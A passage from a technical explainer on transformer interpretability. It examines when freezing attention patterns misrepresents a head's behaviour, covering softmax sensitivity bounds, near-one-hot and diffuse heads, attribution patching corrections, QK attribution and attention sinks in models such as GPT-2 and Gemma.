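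Changing the query shifts every token's score by an amount that depends on that token's key. Suppose that, along the direction in which the query changes, the keys are +1 for tokens with a value of +1 and −1 for the others. Raising the query by 0.1 then produces the aligned change in the fourth column. The output moves by 0.10 whether there are 100 tokens or a million, because the covariance is an average over the pattern and doesn't shrink as tokens are added. Real keys and values are unlikely to align this closely, but we should still expect some correlation because a head computes both from the same source vector.

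Independent noise in the scores mostly averages out. If each score moves at random with standard deviation σ, the output moves with standard deviation `σ √(Σ_j p_j² (v_j − o)²)`. In a uniform pattern over n tokens, this is σ times the standard deviation of the values, divided by √n. The noise therefore has a tenth of the effect of the aligned change with 100 tokens, and a hundredth with 10,000 tokens.

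The squared weights in that expression also appear in Gibson's explanation of why some broad heads are stable. Gibson treats the tokens of a text as independent draws and shows that the softmax denominator stays close to its average when the sum of squared weights is small. The weights here are those the head would give to positions if every token were identical. Tokens in real text aren't independent, so the argument shows only that this stability is possible, and measurements of actual averaging heads are needed to tell whether it holds for them.

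A near tie between two tokens with different values (second row) is at least as risky to freeze as a diffuse pattern. It is equally sensitive to the aligned change, 7 times as sensitive to independent noise, and 50 times as sensitive to a change in one score. But its entropy is far lower, so a researcher who ranked the three heads by entropy would freeze the tied head before the diffuse one.

Value spread can also change the ranking. Suppose one head has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens whose values differ by 10, while another spreads its weight evenly over many tokens whose values differ by at most 1. Under score changes of up to 0.1, the sharp head's output can move by about 0.18 and the diffuse head's by only 0.05.

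Which column applies depends on what the researcher changes. Editing one source token's vector just before the head reads it changes one key. Editing that token's vector several layers earlier may also change other tokens' keys in related ways. Editing the destination token's vector changes the query. All these figures are for small changes, and a large enough change can switch even a very sharp head to a different token.

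### Published limits on sensitivity

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that this constant is 1/2 for softmax under any ℓp norm (the standard ways of measuring a vector's size), as long as scores and weights use the same norm. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1, and one had reported 1/4.

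If the size of a change is its largest single entry, Nair's analysis also gives a constant for each pattern, 2m(1 − m), where m is the maximum weight, which limits how far any one weight can move. When m is at least one half, this agrees with the limit on the total weight moved, because the top token forms one side of the worst split. For diffuse patterns the two differ greatly. In a uniform pattern over 100 tokens, Nair's constant is about 0.02, so score changes of 0.1 can't move any single weight by more than 0.002. But the aligned change in the table still moves 5% of the total weight through many tiny shifts, so a small constant of this type doesn't make a diffuse head safe to freeze.

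Nair also measured the constant in real models, by adding small random changes to the attention scores of GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and recording the largest ratio of the change in the weights to the change in the scores. The experiment used 100 prompts from each of two datasets. On one dataset the largest ratios were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3, so some heads in trained models are about as sensitive as softmax allows at some positions. But these are maxima over every head, layer and position, so they don't show how common such positions are. They could come from a few near ties, perhaps early in a prompt, where a head can see only a few tokens.

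Yudin and colleagues measure size by ordinary Euclidean length and obtain a narrower estimate. They show that the softmax constant for a pattern lies between the second-largest weight, r, and `m(1 − m + r)`, where m is the largest weight. The constant is close to one half for a tie between two tokens, 0 for a one-hot pattern and 1/n for a uniform pattern over n tokens. In a large vision transformer, their estimate was off by an average of 3.5%, while the formula 2m(1 − m) was off by 85%. Their estimate is more accurate because it takes the second-largest weight into account. A head with weights of 0.6 and 0.35 on its top two tokens has a constant of at least 0.35, however it distributes the rest.

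The 1/n for uniform patterns has the same problem as Nair's constant. It only offsets the growth of two other lengths, those of the score changes and the list of values, as the number of tokens increases. In the 100-token example, the aligned score changes have a combined length of 0.1 × √100 = 1. Multiplying by 1/100 gives a change in the weights of length 0.01. The list of values has a length of 10, so the output change is still 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

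Yudin and colleagues also limit the derivative of a whole head, leaving out W_O:

`‖J‖ ≤ ‖W_V‖ ( ‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ max_i c_i )`

Here P is the table of attention weights for all positions, X holds the tokens' vectors, A combines the query and key matrices, c_i is the softmax constant at position i, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The term with ‖P‖ bounds the part of the response that freezing keeps, and the other bounds the pattern term, which freezing leaves out. Since ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to the text's length n, it can cancel the 1/n of a uniform pattern, so diffuse heads don't become safe to freeze in long texts by this measure either. Because the bound uses the maximum over positions, a single near tie can set it for the whole head.

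They then tested whether reducing this sensitivity changes a model's behaviour by training vision transformers with a penalty on large softmax constants, which pushes patterns towards either one-hot or uniform. On CIFAR-100 images, accuracy under one adversarial attack (tiny changes to an image, chosen to cause errors) rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. The derivative of the whole model also shrank considerably. This suggests that changes in the patterns account for a real part of how these models respond to small changes in the input. The experiment doesn't isolate the pattern term, though, because the penalty may have changed what the models learned in other ways.

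The total response also depends on text length. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that an attention layer's Lipschitz constant grows no faster than the square root of the text length n for input vectors of bounded size. In BERT and GPT-2, they found that it grew roughly as n^(1/4) on ordinary text and as √n on inputs they built to be difficult.

These growth rates don't measure the freezing error, because they include the part of the response that a frozen map keeps. If every position puts all its weight on the same token, a change to that token reaches all n outputs, and the length of the combined change grows as √n even with the pattern frozen. Attention sinks come close to this arrangement. Castin and colleagues also show that when the token vectors are very large, the constant stops depending on their size, except in rare configurations. This fits the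 covariance formula, since larger vectors widen the gaps between scores. Nearly every pattern then becomes one-hot, and the only exceptions are near ties.

No single constant bounds a head's response for every input, because each attention score is a product of two vectors and becomes more sensitive as the vectors grow. The bounds in terms of ε avoid this problem, but they assume the researcher knows how far the scores moved. In practice, the researcher has to measure that for each change.

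### When attended tokens have similar values

A head can be diffuse and still have a tiny pattern term if the tokens it attends to contribute the same thing. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* proves a version of this for the gradient of a model's output with respect to an attention score. Let g_j be the rate at which a chosen logit rises with the weight on token j. Then

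`∂(logit)/∂s_j = p_j Σ_k p_k (g_j − g_k)`

This is the one-key case of the covariance formula, with g in place of the values. If g is the same for every token whose weight exceeds a small threshold, only the remaining tokens contribute to the sum. By the proposition, the gradient is then at most the threshold times p_j times the sum of |g_j − g_k| over those tokens, so it goes to zero as the threshold does.

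The stated limit can be loose because it counts each barely attended token as if it had the full threshold weight. With a threshold of 0.01 and 1,000 such tokens, the combined weight would be 10, but the real total can't exceed 1. The gradient is at most p_j times the total weight on those tokens, times the largest difference in g. In a diffuse head with many small weights, those tokens may hold most of the attention, and the proposition then gives only a weak bound.

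Similar values make freezing accurate for small changes, but not necessarily for large ones. Suppose a head has weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 on tokens with values of 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 0.90. Lowering the first token's score by 3 moves most of its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output falls only to 0.83. Lowering the second token's score by 3 instead has the same effect. Lowering both scores by 3 moves most of the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.31. This drop is almost four times the sum of the two separate drops. The frozen map predicts no change in any of these cases, which is nearly right when one score is lowered but badly wrong when both are.

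The paper calls this "attention self-repair", because the softmax compensates for the loss of one token by giving more weight to another with the same information. The researchers looked for it among the 1% of attention weights with the most influence on the output. They counted a case when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and their values of g varied by less than a tenth of the average. Every input contained such cases, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

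Low value spread among influential tokens is therefore easy to find in real models, although the counts don't show what share of heads it protects. A model with 500 heads computes about 2.5 million attention weights on a 100-token text, so several hundred cases could be a small part of the top 1%, which would contain about 25,000 weights. The researchers chose the cut-offs to produce a countable set of examples, and different cut-offs would give different totals.

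To fix this, the paper calculates the gradients as if the softmax were flatter, which brings more tokens with different contributions into the sum and approximates the effect of changing several scores at once. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't always the right quantity. If an intervention moves only one of the redundant scores, the ordinary small gradient is correct, and so is a frozen attention pattern that leaves the scores out.

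## When does a near-one-hot head act as a fixed router?

When one token has nearly all of a head's weight, the frozen map comes down to a single operation. If that token, t, has weight m, the head's output is

`output = m W_OV x_t + (1 − m) r`

where r is the attention-weighted average of what the head would copy from the other tokens. At m = 0.99, the second term usually contributes about 1% of the output. (The exception is a head whose top token has a very short value vector, such as an attention sink.) Freezing therefore turns the head into a fixed route: take the vector at token t, multiply it by W_OV, and add the result at the destination.

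The head recomputes its attention scores on a new or edited text, so it may route information from a different token. Whether it does depends on how far the scores move and on the margin, the gap in attention score between the top token and the next-highest one. A near-one-hot pattern doesn't show how close the head is to switching.

### Heads that copy from one token

A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, studied one in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B, which uses rotary position embeddings. They show how such a head can work from position alone. Suppose every token has the same key, and every query is that same vector turned back by one position's rotation. The rotary embeddings then align each query exactly with the key one position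 earlier and with no other key. This idealised head's attention pattern therefore doesn't depend on the words in the text.

The real head comes close to this. At seven positions in one text, the previous token's score ranged from 13.7 to 35.3 but was always at least 10.6 above the current token's score. The words clearly affect the scores, but the gap stayed wide enough that they hardly affected which of the two tokens got the weight.

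An induction head depends much more on content. In the Aunt Sally text, it attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" because an earlier head has added information about the first "Aunt" to the vector at "Sally". Changing either "Aunt" can remove the match.

Name-mover heads are best known from the indirect object identification task. Given "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", they attend from the last word to "Jessica" and copy the name. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced the information that determines where heads attend in this task. In GPT-2 small, this information depended strongly on the order of the names in the prompt. In a small Pythia model, it depended on finer details of wording. When the task was translated into other languages, the models reused many of the same heads,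 but the information that determined where they attended was often specific to one language.

Once frozen, these heads all pass one token's vector through the OV matrix. The frozen pattern doesn't show whether the route was set by position or by a match between words, and the same pattern may arise through different mechanisms on different prompts.

### How far the scores can move

Suppose only two tokens compete for a head's attention, and the top token's score before the softmax is higher by a margin M. Its weight is `1 / (1 + exp(−M))`, so a weight of 0.99 corresponds to a margin of about 4.6. The table shows what happens as the margin falls. The third column gives the linear estimate from the gradient at the starting point, which is what a method based on small changes would predict.

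| Fall in margin | Real weight of the top token | Gradient estimate | Frozen pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

For a fall of 1, all three figures are close, and the head can reasonably be treated as a fixed route. For a fall of 6, the real weight drops by 0.79, while the gradient gives a drop of only 0.06 and the frozen pattern gives none. The gradient includes the softmax, but the softmax is nearly flat at a weight of 0.99, so its slope there gives almost no information about the steep part further along. So in a near-one-hot head, the frozen map and the true gradient can agree closely and both be badly wrong about a large change.

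If no score moves by more than ε, the margin shrinks by at most 2ε, which happens when the top token's score falls by ε and its rival's rises by ε. A token that starts with 0.99 of the weight therefore keeps at least 0.9 if no score moves by more than about 1.2, and at least half if no score moves by more than about 2.3. These limits hold for any number of rivals because they depend only on the ratio between the top token's weight and the combined weight of the others.

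The number of rival tokens matters when an edit changes only one of them. A weight of 0.99 can come from a score margin of 4.6 over a single rival or 11.5 over each of 1,000 rivals. Raising one rival's score by 6 cuts the top token's weight to 0.20 in the first case but only to 0.986 in the second. Lowering the top token's own score by 6 cuts it to 0.20 in both cases. A researcher therefore can't tell from a maximum weight of 0.99 alone whether a change to another token could redirect the head, and would also need the scores, or at least the second-largest weight.

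### Why margins wear thin in long texts

If N rivals all have the same score, the top token's weight is `1 / (1 + N exp(−M))`. This is the two-token formula with the margin reduced by ln N, so a tenfold increase in rivals has the same effect as reducing the margin by 2.3. At a margin of 8, the top token's weight is 0.97 against 100 rivals and 0.23 against 10,000. With about 3,000 rivals its weight is 0.5, which is where the pattern is most sensitive to small changes in the scores.

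Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, give the proof mentioned earlier that no head attending over the whole text can escape this. The argument has four steps:

1. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors that enter the first layer come from a bounded region.
2. MLPs are continuous functions, which turn a bounded region of this kind into another bounded region. Attention takes weighted averages, which can't leave the region that contains the values. The vectors in every layer therefore stay within limits that don't depend on the text's length.
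3. Queries and keys are then bounded too, and so is the spread δ between the highest and lowest attention scores.
4. No token's exponentiated score can be more than exp(δ) times another's, so among n tokens no weight can exceed exp(δ)/n. As n grows, this goes to zero.

The proof doesn't give the text length at which a particular head becomes diffuse, because that length depends on δ. If a head's top token had a margin of 20 over every other token, it would still get 0.9 of the weight in a text of 50 million tokens. To measure δ in practice, Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two Gemma models. The spread δ averaged 5.7 across the heads of the 2B model, with a maximum of 14.8, and 5.8 across those of the 7B model, with a maximum of 32.7.

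These averages are small for a text of that length. A head with a spread of 5.8 can't put more than about 8% of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens, and it would need a spread of at least 10.5 to put 90% there. If the averages describe positions late in the file, most heads in these models were far from near-one-hot at those positions. That is hard to reconcile with how common strong attention sinks are, although the sink figures given earlier come from other models and sometimes from texts of only 64 tokens. The two papers also may not measure scores on the same scale, because Barbero and colleagues list a head in the same 7B model with scores about 300 apart, far beyond the maximum that Veličković and colleagues report.

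Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with a single attention head on sets of at most 16 items, to find the largest item and report which of ten classes it belongs to. The head attended sharply to the right item at those sizes, and the model was 98.6% accurate on sets of 16. Accuracy fell to 89.7% at 128 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384, which is hardly better than guessing.

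This decline comes partly from smaller gaps between items, as well as the larger number of items. The researchers drew the items' sizes at random between 0 and 1, so the largest item is closer to the runner-up in larger sets. The average gap between the two is about 0.06 with 16 items and 0.00006 with 16,384. As the gap shrinks, the wrong item sometimes gets the highest score. When the researchers sharpened the softmax at test time, accuracy at 1,024 items rose only from 53.8% to 57.7%. Sharpening can move weight from many low-scoring items back to the top-scoring one, but it can't help much when the wrong item has the highest score.

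In circuit analysis, the practical risk is assuming that a head described from short prompts behaves the same way in long texts. Veličković and colleagues note that researchers have found induction heads and other well-known heads to be sharp on inputs like those seen in training. In a long text, the same head may no longer copy from a single token.

### A head with two states

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B shows that a head can be near-one-hot almost everywhere without having a fixed route. Barbero and colleagues give the example of "I'm", which the model splits into "I", an apostrophe and "m", with a start token in front. The head attends to the apostrophe at "m" and to the start token at every other position.

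The attention scores explain both states. An apostrophe in the previous position scores about 7, the start token about 2, and everything else between roughly 0 and −12. After an apostrophe, the margin of 5 over the start token gives the apostrophe about 0.99 of the weight. At other positions, the start token has the highest score.

Barbero and colleagues traced the default state to one pair of numbers in the queries and keys. Rotary embeddings rotate each pair at its own speed, and this pair is one of the slowest. At ordinary tokens, the query and key point in almost opposite directions in this pair, which lowers the score by about 5 (after the usual division by a constant). The start token has a different key, so the same query raises its score by about 1.6. The effect hardly depends on distance because the pair makes only about a quarter of a turn over Gemma's 8,000-token context. To detect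 an apostrophe one place back, the head uses the fastest-turning pairs, which are sensitive to exact position.

In a later paper on attention sinks, Barbero and colleagues compare the head to an "if-else" statement. Because the value vectors differ so much in length, the head changes the residual stream a lot in the "if" state and very little in the "else" state.

In either state, one token holds almost all the weight, and a frozen map reproduces the output almost entirely from that token. Freezing becomes a problem when an edit changes the state. The table shows the weight on the previous position when an ordinary token there scores −5, ignoring all tokens except that one and the start token.

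| Edit to the previous token | Weight before | Real weight after | Gradient estimate | Frozen pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apostrophe becomes an ordinary token | 0.993 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.993 |
| Ordinary token becomes an apostrophe | 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

In the first row, the frozen map copies the new token's vector at nearly full strength, while the real head falls back to the start token and adds almost nothing. In the second row, the frozen map adds almost nothing, while the real head makes one of its largest updates. Each frozen pattern accurately describes the head in one state. A researcher could work out the rule by comparing thousands of frozen patterns, but no single pattern contains it, and neither do the derivatives taken in either state.

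The apostrophe state has a larger margin than the default state. If ordinary tokens all scored −5, the start token would lead each of them by 7 and the apostrophe would lead each by 12. At 100 tokens, both states would be sharp. At 8,000 tokens, the apostrophe would still get about 0.95 of the weight when present, but the start token's share in the default state would drop to about 0.12. Actual scores vary from token to token, so these figures are only illustrative. Barbero and colleagues expect such mechanisms to disperse as texts get longer, and they note that their description of the two states applies only to texts like those in training.

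### What gradients miss when attention is saturated

Attribution patching, a common way of finding the components that matter for a model's answer, can be unreliable at the flat ends of the softmax. It approximates activation patching, which measures a component's effect directly by running the model on one prompt, replacing the component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and seeing how much the loss changes. Activation patching takes a separate run for every component, which can mean billions of runs for a large model. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation on the first prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component.

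Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tested these estimates against real patching in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found that attribution patching could rank an important query or key very low when the head's attention was saturated on the first prompt. The table of margins above shows why. If a patched query lowers a margin of 4.6 by 6, the gradient estimate is a loss of only 0.06 in attention weight, but the head now attends mainly to another token.

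Their correction, which they call the QK fix, recomputes the softmax and leaves the gradient to handle only what comes after it. For a query, it works as follows:

1. Take the head's keys from the first prompt and its query from the second.
2. Run them through the softmax to get the weights the head would have with the new query, A′_j.
3. Subtract the original weights, A_j, to get the real change in attention to each token.
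4. Multiply each change by the slope of the loss L with respect to that weight, and add up the results: `estimate = Σ_j (A′_j − A_j) × ∂L/∂A_j`.

For keys, the researchers swap in one token's key at a time and add up the effects at every position that attends to it. A naive version would be slow on long prompts, but they found a way to correct all keys and queries together using less compute than two extra forward passes.

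Their clearest evidence comes from Pythia-12B on one pair of prompts, in which the model names the country of a given city (Barcelona in one prompt and Beijing in the other). The researchers ranked the queries, keys, values and outputs of all heads by their true effect and by the effect that attribution patching estimated. Many components with large true effects, especially queries and keys, ranked low in the estimates. Patching these components often changed an attention weight by a large amount, which points to saturation. The QK fix removed much of the error. A second correction, for components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, helped less on this pair.

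One prompt pair is weak evidence for how often this happens, but the comparison is strong because real patching measures the true effect. Kramár and colleagues also tested the estimates on other prompts, including a pair of unrelated sentences. Attribution patching generally worked well and missed only a small minority of components, and the QK fix usually improved it. The missed components may still matter a great deal to someone reconstructing a circuit, since a missed query or key is often the reason a head attends where it does.

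The QK fix still approximates everything after the softmax by a straight line. Integrated gradients, an older technique, averages the slope at several points between the two activations. In the two-token example, averaging over enough points recovers the full drop of 0.79, because some points fall on the steep part of the softmax. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods of this kind on MIB, a benchmark for finding the components behind a model's behaviour, where higher scores are better. Multiplying each activation by its gradient scored 0.15 on average. A method labelled "RelP+QK", which probably includes a correction similar to the QK fix, scored 0.29. Integrated gradients scored 0.47 with 10 steps and did no better with 30.

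The ranking fits the idea that a slope at one point predicts large changes poorly, but it doesn't isolate attention, since MLPs and normalisation layers are nonlinear too. The gains also vary a lot. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, "RelP+QK" raised the score from 0.09 to 0.36, close to the 0.39 of integrated gradients. On the same task in a Qwen model, the score stayed at 0.06, while integrated gradients reached 0.43.

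### When the choice of token is the question

Attribution patching at least gives queries and keys a score. A method with frozen patterns gives them none, which in many cases leaves out the part of the computation researchers most want to understand. Working with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic revisited prompts for which frozen-pattern graphs had been uninformative. They think the main question on such prompts is often which heads carried the information and why those heads attended where they did.

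Their method, QK attribution, breaks an attention score down into parts. They first write the vectors at the destination and the source as sums of features, which they get by training a separate network, plus a constant and a leftover error. Multiplying out the score gives one term for every pair of a destination component and a source component. These terms add up to the score exactly, and the researchers sort them by size. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, so they know which heads to examine.

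For the Aunt Sally prompt, QK attribution filled the gap in the frozen graph by showing why the heads attended to "Sally":

- At "Sally", features for a first name combined with features at "Aunt" for a title that comes before a name. The heads involved copied "Aunt" information forward by one token, so that "Sally" was marked as the name of an aunt.
- At the second "Aunt", the heads that copied "Sally" had two main reasons for a high score. One favoured names of any kind, and the other favoured names of aunts and uncles.

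The experiment described earlier, in which the researchers scaled down the aunt-or-uncle features, supports the second of these reasons.

A longer version of the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary". The score for "Sue" had two sources. Features for "Mary" at the destination matched features for "the token after Mary" at the source, and aunt-or-uncle features at the two positions matched each other. Either match raises the score by itself, so removing one might leave "Sue" with the highest score. How much attention "Sue" lost would depend on its remaining margin. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a great simplification, since many smaller terms also contribute.

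In the multiple-choice example, the question is in what year World War II ended, the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answers "B". The frozen graph linked the "B" in the list to the "B" in the answer, but did not show why the model hadn't copied "A" or "C". In the heads that carried this link, QK attribution showed that features for "correct answer" at the source tokens raised the attention scores. Part of this increase came from the constant in the query, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. This tendency was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

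To test this, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features at the tokens for option B. In a second run they also added the features at A, and in a third they added them at C instead. They again made these changes only to the inputs to the attention scores. They plot how the model's answer shifted and regard the experiments as confirming the mechanism. The "correct answer" feature on 1945 seems to come from features for the date and for the end of the war, but the researchers couldn't trace how the model combined them because the unexplained error in the graph hid the connections between tokens.

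In a third case, the answer depends on which heads attend. Asked whether a banana is yellow, the model says yes, and asked whether it is red, the model says no. In both versions, the graph led back to the "banana" token, and the features there did not explain the difference. One group of heads had high scores when the stated color matched the fruit, and another group had high scores when it didn't. The first group turned the "banana" information into a signal that the property was plausible, and the second turned much the same information into a signal that the statement was wrong.

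Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the destination inputs to these heads' attention scores. The first group attended less to "banana", the second group attended more, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling the output of a single head was enough to change the answer. Similar heads responded to whether a sum such as "18+5=23" was correct. With the patterns frozen, a researcher could see that a head from the second group had copied something from "banana", but not that the model used this attention to test whether the statement was true.

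QK attribution decomposes the attention scores, but because of the softmax, an attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A feature that adds 3 to the score of "Sally" explains little if it adds 3 to every other name as well. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They can compute the terms at every position, including negative ones that lower another token's score, but they had no automatic way to find the important ones and had to look for them by hand.

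Some later methods account for the competition between source tokens. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) measures an earlier component's influence on a head by the standard deviation of its score contributions across source tokens. A contribution that is the same for every token counts as zero. But the measure treats all tokens equally, so a component whose contributions differ only among barely attended tokens can get a high value while moving almost no attention weight.

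For one head attending from one token to another, Franco and colleagues split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, then split each output along the directions to which the head's QK matrix responds. They use integrated gradients to estimate each piece's effect on the attention weight, computed with the actual softmax. They then remove the pieces in order of importance, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are those that maintain the margin. An earlier version of the method replaced the softmax with a linear substitute and included many unnecessary components. For indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit shrank from 688 components to 87 in the newer version.

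A circuit that brings the weight below the threshold passes the method's main test by design, so its smaller size alone doesn't show that it is right. The researchers got better evidence by deleting some of the selected pieces from the model, which often changed its performance on the task measurably but hardly altered the residual stream. The pieces are only partly interpretable. An automated procedure found a reliable short description for 63% of them in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

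Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The team replaces both the attention layers and the MLPs with interpretable substitutes, and the graphs have a new type of node for attention.

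## Do diffuse heads change sharply when their input changes slightly?

The evidence from real models is mixed, and the answer depends mostly on what changes. Editing one token among hundreds barely changes a diffuse head's attention pattern, but a new query or a different kind of text can change it a lot. The rule of thumb's warning against freezing diffuse heads rests on the expectation that even a slight change to the input will redistribute their attention, because no token leads by a wide margin. The top token in a near-one-hot head does have such a lead, so the head can absorb small changes.

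### The argument for fragility

As shown earlier, a diffuse pattern changes most when the scores of tokens holding half its weight rise relative to the rest. A new query can cause this across the whole text. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens, half of them about money and half about the weather. A new query raises the score of every money token by 1 and lowers the score of every weather token by 1. The money tokens' share of the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.88. No single weight exceeds 0.002 before or after, and the effective number of tokens falls only from 1,000 to about 720, so the head still looks diffuse. If a near-one-hot head starts with a weight of 0.99 on its top token, score changes of the same size would leave that token with at least 0.93. Freezing the diffuse head's pattern would miss its large shift toward the money tokens.

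Some indirect evidence suggests that diffuse patterns change more than near-one-hot ones. The heads that *From Rigid to Dynamic* classes as rigid always have an entropy below a tiny value such as 0.00001. The paper calls their attention dense, but by the usual definition an entropy that low means a one-hot pattern. The entropy of the dynamic heads varies with the query. This evidence is weak because queries at different positions can differ greatly, and a head can switch to a different token without its entropy changing.

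### One changed word in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues tested this more directly in their paper on attention sinks. They gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare that calls him "the greatest writer in the English language", then changed "greatest" to "best". Both versions have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up. They compared the two versions' representations throughout the model, with and without the start token.

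Without the start token, changing one word altered the representations much more than with it, and the attention patterns of the four plotted heads became much smoother. At first glance, this suggests that diffuse heads are fragile, and that without the token that keeps attention patterns sharp, one changed word disturbs the representations of the whole text.

A changed word can affect other positions in two ways. Heads may attend as before and copy part of the changed token's vector, or the change may alter the attention weights. Freezing the attention pattern preserves the copying and removes only the change in weights. Barbero and colleagues study the copying, which they call mixing.

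Their mathematical argument deals only with the copying. It limits how strongly token i's input vector can affect token j's vector after L layers:

`‖∂v_j / ∂v_i‖ ≤ C^L × Σ_paths (ᾱ_1 × ᾱ_2 × … × ᾱ_L)`

A path is a sequence of positions, one per layer, along which information could travel from i to j. Each ᾱ is the attention weight for one step of the path, summed over the layer's heads, plus a term for the residual stream, which carries information forward at the same position. C depends on the sizes of the model's matrices. To keep the result readable, Barbero and colleagues assume that queries and keys don't depend on the values, so they don't have to differentiate through the softmax. The bound therefore applies to a network with fixed attention patterns. The real network's sensitivity can exceed this bound, which leaves out how the patterns change with the input.

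If this theorem explains what happened in Gemma 7B, a frozen map would reproduce the effect, and the wide spread of the edit would not be a reason against freezing diffuse heads.

The experiment doesn't show whether the theorem explains the result, because the attention patterns were free to change. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a sink with a value of 0 and divides the other 0.1 evenly among 100 tokens, half with a value of +1 and half with −1. Removing the sink raises each token's weight from 0.001 to 0.01, so the head copies ten times as much of any change in a token's value. If a new query instead moves the scores by 0.1 in line with the values, the output moves by 0.10 without the sink and 0.01 with it. Either effect would make the response larger without the sink. A third run would separate them by keeping the edited word but freezing the patterns at those of the original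 paragraph. Any difference between that run and the edited run with unfrozen patterns would come from changes in the weights.

The evidence is also limited to one edit to one paragraph in one model, and Barbero and colleagues present it as plots without a summary statistic.

### What else changes when the sink goes

Removing the start token broadens attention patterns, but it can also make a model much worse at predicting text. Barbero and colleagues found this in a small model trained with the token always in first place. In a second model, whose tokens could attend only to their own document and the start token, removing the start token raised the loss from 2.67 to 7.78 and cut the share of heads with sinks from 91% to zero. Heads in a model this impaired may not respond to an edited word the way diffuse heads in a working model do. Barbero and colleagues measured these losses in their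 own small models, so it is unclear how much removing the token harms Gemma 7B.

Another of their models would make a better test. They trained it with a start token before every document but did not fix one in the first position of the input. Removing the start token at test time lowered the share of heads with sinks from 83% to 50% but raised the loss only from 2.67 to 2.68. Repeating the word swap on this model with and without the token would compare sharper and more diffuse patterns at nearly the same loss.

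Sinks also arise differently in different models, so the same edit may have different effects. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in the small GPT-2 model to a learned circuit. Each head adds a constant vector, the query bias, to all its queries. The first layer's MLP turns the encoding of the first position into a vector with a few very large entries, and the heads' key matrices turn that vector into a key that matches the query bias. The first position therefore gets a high attention score whatever the current token is.

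They tested this with interventions on 300 short texts of prose, mathematics and code. They measured the average attention weight that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first position in layers 4 to 11.

| Intervention | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |
| Set three key-matrix columns that carry the signal to zero | 0.367 |
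| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first position the second position's encoding | 0.017 |

In GPT-2, then, the sink forms at the first position, whichever token is there. Deleting the first token would presumably move the sink to the next one, whereas deleting the start token in Gemma 7B made the patterns smoother. The interventions that weaken the GPT-2 sink alter vectors or matrices that the heads may also use for other purposes, so they too may change more than the breadth of the patterns.

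The query bias adds a fixed amount to the first token's score at every destination, and changing the destination token's vector doesn't affect that amount. A head that looks diffuse when the first token is left out may therefore still have a fairly safe margin in normal use, because it attends to the first token by default.

### Six broad heads in GPT-2

Gibson studied diffuse heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Six of the layer's twelve heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) spread their attention widely, with weights that decline slowly with distance. Other heads concentrate on nearby tokens or attend almost evenly to the whole text.

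In this layer, each token's vector is the sum of a token embedding and a position vector. If a key were likewise a part for the token plus a part for the position, the attention score would be a sum of two terms, and exponentiating it would give a product. The weight on position i would then be

`A_i = pos_i × c(x_i) / D`, where `D = Σ_j pos_j × c(x_j)`

Here pos_i is the positional weight, and c(x_i) is a content factor that depends on which token is at position i. D is the softmax denominator after the positional weights are scaled to sum to 1. *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2*, a LessWrong post, describes the positional weights as the pattern the head would have if every token were identical. These weights depend slightly on the current token but not on any of the others.

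The split is not exact, because the layer normalisation before the head divides each vector by its length, which depends on token and position together. Gibson replaces that length with approximations, which work because the token embeddings are nearly at right angles to the position vectors and the lengths of the position vectors change slowly along the text. The typical total variation distance of 0.05 mentioned earlier measures only the error of this split, since each approximate pattern still uses a denominator calculated from its own text. It doesn't include the error from the next step, in which Gibson holds the denominator fixed.

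### Why the denominator settles down

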